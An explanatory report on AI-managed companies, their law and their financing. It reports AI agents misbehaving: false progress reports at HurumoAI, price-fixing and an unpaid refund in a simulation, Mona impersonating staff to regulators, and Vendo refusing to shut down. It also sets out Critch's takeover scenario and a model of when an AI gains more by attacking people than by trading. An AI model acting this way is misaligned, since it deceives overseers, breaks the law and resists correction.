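Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, that AI systems would run and people would own. A public register would list the owners. Each A-corp would have a secret key, and an act would legally count as the A-corp's only if it had a certificate from that key. The AI system in charge could give other programs narrower permissions, such as reading the household's network settings or spending up to $100. A bank or seller would check each permission against the register. After an incident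 like the one with the FBI, investigators could trace the permissions back to a human owner.

An A-corp's owners are entitled to its surplus, and can take out all its assets as dividends and wind it up. Victims can sue the A-corp for everything it has, and can pursue the owners personally if the owners gave it too little capital, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily, because some buyers and sellers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They propose eventually requiring AI agents that deal with the public to use A-corps, and requiring businesses to check that they do.

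Delaware, where most of America's largest companies are incorporated, is considering something similar. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a draft bill for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" that would need no directors or employees and would own property and make contracts in its own name. An AI agent would manage the company, and a member would have a role like a shareholder's. The member would be liable for the company's debts only in limited cases, such as fraud or a failure to keep it adequately capitalised. State officials would decide which companies could take part in a trial, and the law would expire after 36 months unless lawmakers extended it. Lawmakers return in January 2027. The member can be another company, so these terms alone do not guarantee that a human is ultimately in charge.

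WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* reports objections from legal scholars, including David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania, who worries about "outsourcing liability". Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, replies that the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

Limited liability looks like the weak point of both proposals. Suppose an owner runs 1,000 delivery robots through one company with $5 million in assets. If a robot causes a $2 million accident, the victim can recover the full amount. If the owner instead sets up 1,000 companies, each with one robot and $5,000, the victim recovers only $5,000. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes this objection in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He adds that many AI entities run on the same model, so one defect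 could cause harm across all of them at once, and pooling the risk would not work. The developer is best placed to prevent such defects but bears only a small part of the cost under current liability rules.

Arbel and colleagues reply that registration fees and capital requirements would discourage people from creating too many A-corps, and that courts can make the owners of underfunded companies pay. Whether the fees and capital requirements would work depends on how large they are compared with the claims an owner could avoid. A $100 fee would add $100,000 to the cost of splitting up the robot business, which an owner might pay to avoid one $2 million claim. If the company is underfunded, the victim must win a further legal argument before getting any of the owner's money.

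### Legal personhood and the laws against it

If an AI system had full legal personhood, it would itself own the surplus and be the defendant in any lawsuit. The rights that came with that status would determine who could close it down. Courts can dissolve a company even though it is a legal person, but they could hardly do the same to an AI system with something like a human right to life.

Lawmakers have shown little support for the idea. The European Parliament suggested giving some robots the status of "electronic persons" in 2017, but opposed legal personality for AI in 2020. By September 2026, AI Frontiers counted four US states that had banned AI personhood: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Tennessee's 2026 law, as FastDemocracy summarises it, excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state code.

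Other states have considered similar bills:

- **Oklahoma.** The House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Legilist's *HB 3546* lists no action after 21 April.
- **Ohio.** The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood.
- **Missouri.** A House committee voted 10–0 in February for a bill under which no AI system could own property, according to BillTrack50.
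- **Kentucky.** A state representative has requested a bill for 2027 to establish that AI is not a person, as LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* reports.

Lawmakers have had various motives, some of them with little connection to AI. Washington's bill followed a local vote to give legal rights to a river, and it also lists the weather among the things that cannot be persons. The sponsor in Oklahoma wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software. None of the laws has an expiry date, which The Regulatory Review criticises because the science of AI consciousness is unsettled. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law in court.

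The bans change little for now because AI systems had no such rights, but they stop judges from creating them. According to AI Frontiers, the enacted laws leave open whether AI agents can run a corporation. Tennessee's ban is compatible with its recognition of "decentralised autonomous organisations", which make decisions through software, because the legal person is the organisation, not the software. Some newer bills would also bar AI systems from holding corporate office.

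### Would property make AI systems cooperate?

Before they worked on A-corps, Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that property rights for AI would protect people. They consider a capable AI system whose goals conflict with human goals, so people may want to shut it down and it may try to stop them. In their model, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. If the AI system had rights to own property, make contracts and sue, the two sides could trade for years, and both would lose that trade if they fought. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be harmed would do little on its own, because it would not make trade possible.

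Suppose an AI system expects to gain $100 million from an attack, after allowing for the chance of failure, and could instead earn $8 million a year by trading. If it discounts future income at 5% a year, trading is worth $160 million to it, so it does better to keep the peace. If it could earn only $4 million a year, trading would be worth $80 million and it would do better to attack. Even with $8 million a year from trade, it would do better to attack if it grew strong enough to expect a gain of $200 million. The incentive to keep the peace therefore lasts only while trade with people is valuable and the AI system is not too powerful.

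Property rights might make AI systems too powerful. An AI system has no household to support, so it could reinvest all its profit. AI Frontiers warns that an AI system could use property rights to build up wealth or political influence at everyone else's expense, though it adds that a sufficiently powerful system might do this without legal status. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) consider AI personhood both unjustified and disastrous, and their recommendations include control by natural persons.

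Arbel and colleagues answer that AI will earn a large share of income even without A-corps, and that the money may then go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the proceeds, perhaps with less harm to the economy than when they tax people, since an AI system may not value leisure. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical industries or limit their size. An AI system might behave well only until it is strong enough to rebel, but property it holds through A-corps is at least visible, so courts can seize it. Other A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop that system.

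These replies depend on the government staying willing and able to act. If people gradually lost their influence over the state, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the right to vote might not be enough. The replies also depend on AI systems responding to legal penalties, which AI Frontiers considers an open question.

The case for the rights is also in tension with the answer to the objection. An AI system will keep the peace for the sake of its property only if it expects to keep the property. In the example, a 5% chance of confiscation each year would cut the value of the trade from $160 million to about $76 million, which is too little to deter an attack. A 30% tax would leave $112 million, which is enough, but a 40% tax would leave $96 million, which is not. Taking wealth from AI systems because they have too much of it causes this problem, but confiscation as a punishment for crime does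 not, because a system can avoid it by obeying the law.

People own an A-corp's property, which lessens the danger of accumulation but also gives the AI system less to lose. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could take the assets and close the company. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead pay its AI managers by letting them spend some of the money on their own goals. The managers would have no legal claim to this pay, and the owner could stop it at any time.

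## Companies run by AI and the pressure to hand over decisions

Control of a company can pass to AI without an A-corp or any other new legal form. The shareholders and directors stay in place, but AI makes more and more of the decisions.

### From routine tasks to strategy

A hypothetical furniture company first uses AI for single tasks, such as drafting replies to customers and forecasting next month's sales. A person checks each result and decides what to do with it. After a year of good replies, the company lets AI handle all customer service, and a manager reads a weekly summary. A person still sets the department's budget and goals.

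Purchasing is a natural next step, because a system that forecasts sales can also work out how much oak the company will need. Suppose the system recommends 200 orders a day and the purchasing manager has to approve each one. In an eight-hour day she has less than two and a half minutes per order. She rarely has information that the system lacks, so she rejects very few. The directors then let the system place orders below £10,000 without her approval, and they raise the limit when nothing goes wrong.

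Directors can hand over strategy in the same way. The system has the figures on every product, supplier and factory, so the directors ask it which products to drop and where to expand. They still vote, but on options the system drew up, using a summary it wrote.

At some point human approval becomes the slowest step. Suppose a company used to need ten days to respond to a jump in demand, with eight for analysis and two for the directors' approval. If AI cuts the analysis to an hour, approval takes up 48 of the remaining 49 hours. Better AI can then save at most one more hour unless the directors give up their approval. Directors who keep their veto could still lose the ability to use it well if the company has let its purchasing staff go, because nobody would remain who could explain why a recommendation is wrong.

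Most companies seem to be near the start of this process. The consultancy McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, AI use rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. But a firm can count as a user without ceding any control, for example if its staff only use AI to draft advertisements. McKinsey also found that the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating earnings was flat at 37%, so any financial benefit from using agents has been slow to appear.

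### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch tells a story, the Production Web, about where this pressure could lead. The story begins when technology companies start to sell "management assistant" software, which studies a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff and even settle conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including chief executives. Companies that don't use it begin to fall behind.

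The most automated companies then start to trade with one another, because they reply faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more creatively. Suppose a deal takes six messages, three from each side. Two automated companies can finish it in minutes. If one side needs a person to approve each of its messages, and each approval takes a day, the deal takes three days. An automated buyer will prefer the faster supplier whenever the delay would cost more than any difference in price. A supplier run by people can therefore lose orders even if its products are as good, and its owners may automate only to keep customers.

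In Critch's story, the trading companies include suppliers of materials, property, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without input from outside companies, though they still sell to people. One of them extends the management software to engineering, including improving the software itself. Within a few years, software and robots replace the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Banks run by people are too slow for these companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies. Regulators then lose the payment records that might have shown them what the companies were doing.

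Each company roughly aims to maximise production in its industry, but its real objectives are encoded in software that nobody can read. People receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to sue the companies or break them up, because competition law tends to focus on whether consumers are worse off. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

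Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must then relax their own rules or become less important. In the fastest version, software organisations earn money in a new digital currency and buy up property companies. Within a year they are building 100,000 free houses a day, which makes them too popular for governments to oppose easily.

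Critch compares the process, which ends the same way each time, to a group walking to a restaurant. The group keeps going even if one member wanders off, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Shutting down one AI system or company would leave in place the competition that produced it, so Critch wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as make individual systems safer. He takes no position on how quickly the events could happen. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) also treat competitive pressure as making every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.

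For this scenario to happen, AI must make business decisions better or faster than people do, markets must reward companies for using it, and owners must be unable or unwilling to give their companies goals other than production or profit.

Owners' freedom to keep human decision-makers depends on how much the company would save by replacing them. Suppose a company has sales of £100 million and costs of £95 million, and could save £2 million a year by automating these roles. If its rivals automate and pass the same saving on to customers, the company has to match their prices, and its profit falls from £5 million to £3 million. The owners may accept this indefinitely. But if the saving is £6 million, the company loses £1 million a year and must eventually automate or close. A listed company has less freedom than a family firm even when the saving is small, because a buyer could take it over,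 automate it and keep the extra profit.

### Trials with vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has run many of the public trials of AI management. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, began with a simulation, described in their 2025 paper *Vending-Bench*. They gave AI models $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day, and left them to find suppliers, set prices and restock. The best model finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model failed in some runs, often because it misread a delivery schedule, and one model tried to report the daily fee to the FBI.

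In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a later, year-long version of the simulation with about $8,000. Andon Labs reported that the model had promised a refund it never paid and had fixed prices with competing machines. A model that is good at making a profit may therefore also break the law to do so.

That money was not real, but in 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the idea with a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also gave Anthropic employees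 a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. It agreed to stop when someone pointed this out, but started again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic counts that requirement among the most useful changes.

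Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. In one message, it calculated the gap to its sales target as $12,287.25, but its own figures give $12,350.80. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. A company that replaces a human supervisor with a second copy of the same AI therefore has much less oversight than it appears to have.

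In June 2026, Petersson told a Fortune conference that he didn't think humans could run a vending machine much better than an AI agent, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Ten months earlier, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had said that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. The models had improved in between, but Petersson has an interest in making the claim.

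### Real shops and online businesses

In 2026, Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 to run it. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders mainly wanted to find out what AI could and could not handle. Luna, which runs on Claude, chose the goods and hired the decorators and sales staff. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asks a "Board" when it gets stuck.

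Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* (2026) relays a New York Times interview in which an employee, Kaia Rivera, said that Luna, the shop's AI manager, forgets things and that she has to "boss the boss". Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. It also posted one employee's salary in a public channel.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, run by an AI agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. Andon Labs told Euronews (2026) that Mona had obtained permits, designed the menu, found suppliers and recruited the baristas. Mona was worse at routine ordering. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona buying 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee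 Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and on some days ordered the bread too late. Andon Labs thinks Mona forgets past orders once they no longer fit in the text the model can consider at once.

The journalist Evan Ratliff went further and staffed a start-up, HurumoAI, almost entirely with AI agents. He described the results in a November 2025 Wired article, *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives*. The agents did nothing unless prompted, and then often couldn't stop. When Ratliff joked about a company outing, they exchanged over 150 messages about it and used up their credit. They also reported made-up progress, including user tests that never took place. With a Stanford student's help, Ratliff limited how long the agents could talk in meetings, and after about three months they had a working prototype of a web app. The experiment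 is better evidence of how agents work together than of whether they can make a profit.

Skyfall AI, another San Francisco start-up, bought businesses that already had customers. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the system as a network of AI agents that runs three small digital businesses. At one of them, two agents kept passing the same website update back and forth because neither took responsibility for it. Steve-001 then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. In a simulated amusement park that Skyfall had published earlier, people performed several times better than the leading AI agents.

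The table gives the results of the trials that used real money. Nearly all the figures come from the companies that ran the trials, some through press reports.

| Business | Period | What people still did | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | About a month | Restocked the shop and acted as wholesaler | Value fell from about $1,000 to under $800 | Anthropic |
| Project Vend, phase two | Several months | Approved purchases, stacked shelves and sorted out disputes | Loss-making weeks largely disappeared | Anthropic |
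| San Francisco shop | Four months | Served customers and stocked shelves | Down $62,000 | Entrepreneur |
| Stockholm café | About the first month | Made and served food and drink | Sales of $5,700, with over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget gone | Landymore |
| Steve-001's three businesses | Since Skyfall bought them | Set the direction and approved the most important decisions | Monthly revenue up 127.7% at one and down 3% at another; the third is too new to judge | Stanciuc |

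The San Francisco shop's rent is $7,500 a month, or $30,000 over the four months, so it would have been down about $32,000 even without rent. Some of that presumably went on decorating and the first stock. Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian site bzh.life. Rent is about $250 a day, and two full-time employees at $20 an hour would add another $230, which leaves almost nothing for the goods. The estimate makes sense only if it means $500 a day after paying for them.

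The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's token costs matched or exceeded revenue. Ten sales of $6 each would bring in $60, so $60 in token costs would leave nothing for coffee, rent or baristas. A busier café might not need much more management, though, so its token costs could be a far smaller share of sales.

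Buying eggs for a café with no stove was clearly bad management, but the losses may be partly due to the locations or the business ideas. New shops and cafés often lose money at first under human managers too, and neither business had a similar human-run one for comparison.

Skyfall's better result is for revenue, not profit. A business with $10,000 in monthly sales that grew by 127.7% would take in an extra $12,770 a month, but it would be worse off if it spent an extra $15,000 a month on advertising to achieve this. The result could also be luck, since only one of the three businesses succeeded.

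So far, AI managers look fast but not reliably good. They could still spread before they perform as well as human managers, if they are cheap enough. If a human manager costs $5,000 a month and an AI manager costs $1,000, switching saves the owner money as long as the AI's extra mistakes cost less than $4,000 a month. The second phase of Project Vend suggests that simple procedures can prevent many of those mistakes.

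### What could keep people in charge

Fraud could make AI managers expensive. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated a version of the Project Vend agent into giving away its entire stock. During a vote in the Anthropic office on a name for the AI chief executive, one employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a colleague's suggestion. The employee then proposed adding the colleague's own name to the suggested name, and Claudius announced that the colleague had been elected chief executive. Tricking an AI manager could do more damage than tricking one human shopkeeper, because the same trick may work on every shop that uses the same model.

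Agents are getting harder to fool. Before the Fortune conference, about 25 of the magazine's journalists tried to trick an Andon Labs agent called Vendo. Lichtenberg reports that it turned down a request backed by a forged letter on hotel notepaper. The number of requests caused more trouble than the tricks did. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the event.

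Owners also have to answer for what an AI manager does. Mona impersonated two employees in emails to the city's regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Luna paid female employees less, according to the headline of SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). Andon Labs is the legal employer of Luna's staff and guarantees their pay, so an employee with a complaint can sue the company.

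Liability gives owners a reason to keep human approval, but only where approval costs less than the mistakes it prevents. If approval costs £200,000 a year and each mistake would cost £1 million, approval pays for itself only if it prevents at least one mistake every five years. Liability should therefore keep people involved in large and risky decisions for longer than in small ones, and it will keep them involved in fewer decisions as AI makes fewer mistakes.

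Customers may prefer to deal with people. The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, or over $300 a day, so sales had fallen sharply by November. One early customer told Euronews she came to see what an AI manager was like, and such curiosity may have worn off. But the café's customers deal with human baristas and rarely notice who orders the bread. A preference for people is more likely to protect serving jobs than management jobs, and it matters less when the customer is another company looking for the lowest price.

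An owner can dismiss an AI manager without the notice or severance pay a person would expect. The AI manager Vendo refused when a Fortune employee asked it to shut itself down and hand over to a human, but this doesn't show that Andon Labs couldn't switch it off. A manager that resigned whenever a customer asked would be useless. Dismissal gets harder when the company's only working knowledge of its suppliers and prices is in the AI system. The owner may then replace it with another AI system, which removes a bad manager without returning any decisions to people.

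At the Fortune conference, Petersson warned established companies about rivals with "basically no humans in them at all". He thought AI would be able to run a retailer like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. He also told the New York Times, after the shop's first four months, that the experiment showed businesses shouldn't give AI full control. These views are compatible if he expects AI to improve quickly, but the trials so far support only his caution.

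Regulation could remove the competitive disadvantage. If the law required every company to have a person approve large purchases, each would bear a similar cost and none would lose customers to a less careful rival. In the earlier example, the company's rivals would give up their £2 million saving too, so it would have no price cut to match. Critch replies that countries also compete, and Delaware's draft bill for companies without directors suggests that some governments would rather attract AI-run companies than restrain them. A large country could apply the rule to everything sold there, including imports, as many product safety laws do. Foreign companies would then gain little in that market by automating their approvals, though they could still automate them for sales elsewhere.

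Such a rule would also have to define approval carefully. If the rule required only a human signature, the purchasing manager with less than two and a half minutes per order would comply with it. To give her real control, the rule would have to limit how many orders she could approve in a day and require the company to give her information that did not come from the system she was checking. Both requirements would slow the company down, and their benefit would be hard to see in any year when the system made no serious mistakes.

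## How AI computing is paid for and how the investment boom could fail

Somebody has to buy the chips for any AI system, whether it runs a café or bids for freelance work. The money comes from customers' fees, share sales, loans, and the profits that large cloud companies make in their other businesses. Customers' fees are growing quickly but do not yet cover the cost of expansion.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

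OpenAI does not publish its accounts, so its figures come from the press. It had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relays reports on a presentation to investors. The loss figure comes from an unnamed source. The Financial Times puts the loss at $13.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

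Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion and its operating loss was $567 million, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The gap between its revenue and OpenAI's is partly due to accounting. Anthropic counts its sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

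Both companies also quote a run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October, or about $6.75 billion a month. Its actual revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A month before reporting that number, OpenAI had given investors a figure $20 billion higher, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

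OpenAI is on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to unnamed people familiar with its finances cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). They also say OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. If both forecasts are right, its annual cash use will fall by only about a ninth as its revenue triples.

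Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, far more than its operating loss, but most of the net loss used no cash. Anthropic had borrowed by issuing notes that lenders can exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

Serving customers is already profitable for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, serving them cost $2.4 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of its $8.9 billion computing bill went on training, research and its own use of its Claude models. Anthropic could make a large profit for a while by cutting research, but customers who want the best results would then switch to a competitor's newer model.

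Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Payments between the end of those 12 months and the end of 2030 therefore average about $117 billion a year, which sales at October's pace would not cover even if Anthropic had no other costs. Meanwhile, its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

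OpenAI's commitments are harder to establish. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was giving investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. Neither figure separates binding contracts from plans, and both may be out of date.

### A profitable developer is not a self-funding AI system

Anthropic's operating loss was only about 3% of its revenue, so it could plausibly make a profit soon. The profit would belong to its shareholders, and people would decide how to spend it; Claude owns nothing and has no vote. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the seven co-founders own has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust chooses a majority of the directors.

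The developer's profit also doesn't show that any agent covers its own costs. If an accountancy firm pays $500 a month for an agent that costs the developer $200 to run, the developer makes $300 a month even if the agent has never earned the firm any money, but the agent stops running when the firm stops paying.

Cloud companies own much of the computing used for AI, and they pay for it partly with money from advertising, online shopping and office software. A profit at one AI developer therefore would not show that the AI sector finances its own growth.

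### The cloud companies' profits and debts

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-lived assets, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

Until recently they could pay for this easily. In the first nine months of 2025, their businesses brought in $144 billion more cash than they spent on such assets. In the same months of 2026, they spent $496.7 billion of the $498 billion that came in, leaving only $1.3 billion, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent over $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

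The table also shows each company's free cash flow, which is the cash from its business minus its capital spending. Those figures are from the Financial Times, as cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

| Company | Planned spending, 2026 | Spent, January to September | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $175.7 billion | −$33.5 billion |
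| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $132 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $106 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $83.1 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Microsoft's plan probably includes leased equipment that the second column leaves out.

Companies that spend more than they bring in have to draw on their reserves, borrow or sell shares. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The article also cites a Bank of America forecast that the large cloud companies will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their own businesses can cover. The boom therefore depends increasingly on lenders, who may want higher interest or stop lending.

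AI could also weaken search advertising, one of the businesses that pay for it. Google's managers concede that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot do not yet bring in as much advertising money as ordinary search links, Finance.ua reports.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

A chipmaker can create demand for its own chips. If it invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales. Other investors may take these sales as proof that AI is in demand, even though the money came from the chipmaker and not from AI users. If the developer later fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment.

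Anthropic has also raised money from companies that make chips or rent out computing. When it went public, it privately sold $26 billion of shares to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Amazon and Google, which both sell computing to Anthropic, together own 28.4% of it. Anthropic raised a further $79 billion in the public sale, so within days it had raised about three times as much from investors as it had earned from customers in nine months.

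OpenAI has a similar tie to Microsoft, a large shareholder. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. It relies on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified.

Broadcom has gone further than buying shares by guaranteeing part of the financing for Anthropic's equipment. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays a report in Fortune, describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the new company can sell the equipment. If the sale brings in less than 72.5% of what Anthropic still owes, Broadcom will pay the difference. For example, if Anthropic owed $10 billion and the equipment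 sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. Broadcom could have to pay up to about $43 billion.

Under an earlier deal, Broadcom may also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help it make its lease payments. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic's revenue falls short of agreed conditions, so borrowing would become more expensive when Anthropic had less money coming in.

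Companies often lend to their customers, as carmakers do, but this becomes a problem if the borrower doesn't find enough customers of its own. Anthropic's revenue covers its current computing bills. In the second quarter it spent $5.6 billion on computing and had $11.6 billion of revenue, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. It is uncertain whether its revenue will also cover the bills for equipment that has not arrived yet.

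Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs such deals to compete with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some large buyers of its chips. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, warns that these guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating the risk in the wider financial system. His warning seems right. Broadcom might sell the chips for a good price if one developer failed for reasons of its own, but if demand for AI fell everywhere, many owners would be selling chips at once. Suppliers would then owe the most on their guarantees when their own finances were weakest.

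### Chips that need replacing

A data centre's chips lose most of their value within several years, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Its building and power lines may last for decades, as a railway can even after its builders go bankrupt.

Large cloud companies usually spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years. If an industry owns $600 billion of chips that last six years, it must spend $100 billion a year to keep the same capacity, and more to grow. If the chips are worth running for only three years, keeping the same capacity costs $200 billion a year.

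To stay the same size, the industry must therefore keep replacing equipment after the data centres are full. If customers' fees don't cover the replacements, investors and lenders must pay for them. Anthropic has five-year leases on equipment in data centres that partners run for it, so it will need new equipment and the money to pay for it in the early 2030s.

### An economy with two resting points

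An investment boom could rest on a mistake and still change the economy permanently. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, by the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero (2026), models how this might happen. Caballero first published the model in January 2026 and changed it substantially by July. This section describes the July version first.

Output depends on conventional capital, such as tools and buildings, and on labour. AI capital counts as extra labour because it does workers' tasks. Output is A × C^α × N^(1−α), where C is conventional capital, N is total human and AI labour, and A and α are constants. The number of human workers is fixed at 1, and each unit of AI capital adds γ units of labour. AI capital cannot grow beyond a limit, which represents shortages of electricity, data and companies able to use it.

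Investment depends on share prices. Let q be the market value of capital divided by what it would cost to replace. Then:

growth rate of capital = ψ × log q − δ

Here δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to prices. In Caballero's numerical example, δ is 5% and ψ is 0.4, so capital stays constant when q is about 1.13, grows by 2.3% a year when q is 1.2, and shrinks by 5% a year when q is 1.

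The dividend schedule gives the yearly income that owners receive from each unit of capital. It has three parts:

- **Before AI.** Firms use only conventional capital, and the dividend is α × A × K^(α−1), where K is total capital. It falls as capital grows, because each extra hammer has fewer hands to use it.
- **While AI spreads.** Firms add AI labour in step with conventional capital, so hands multiply along with hammers. The dividend stays at α × A × b^(1−α), where b = (1−α)γ/α.
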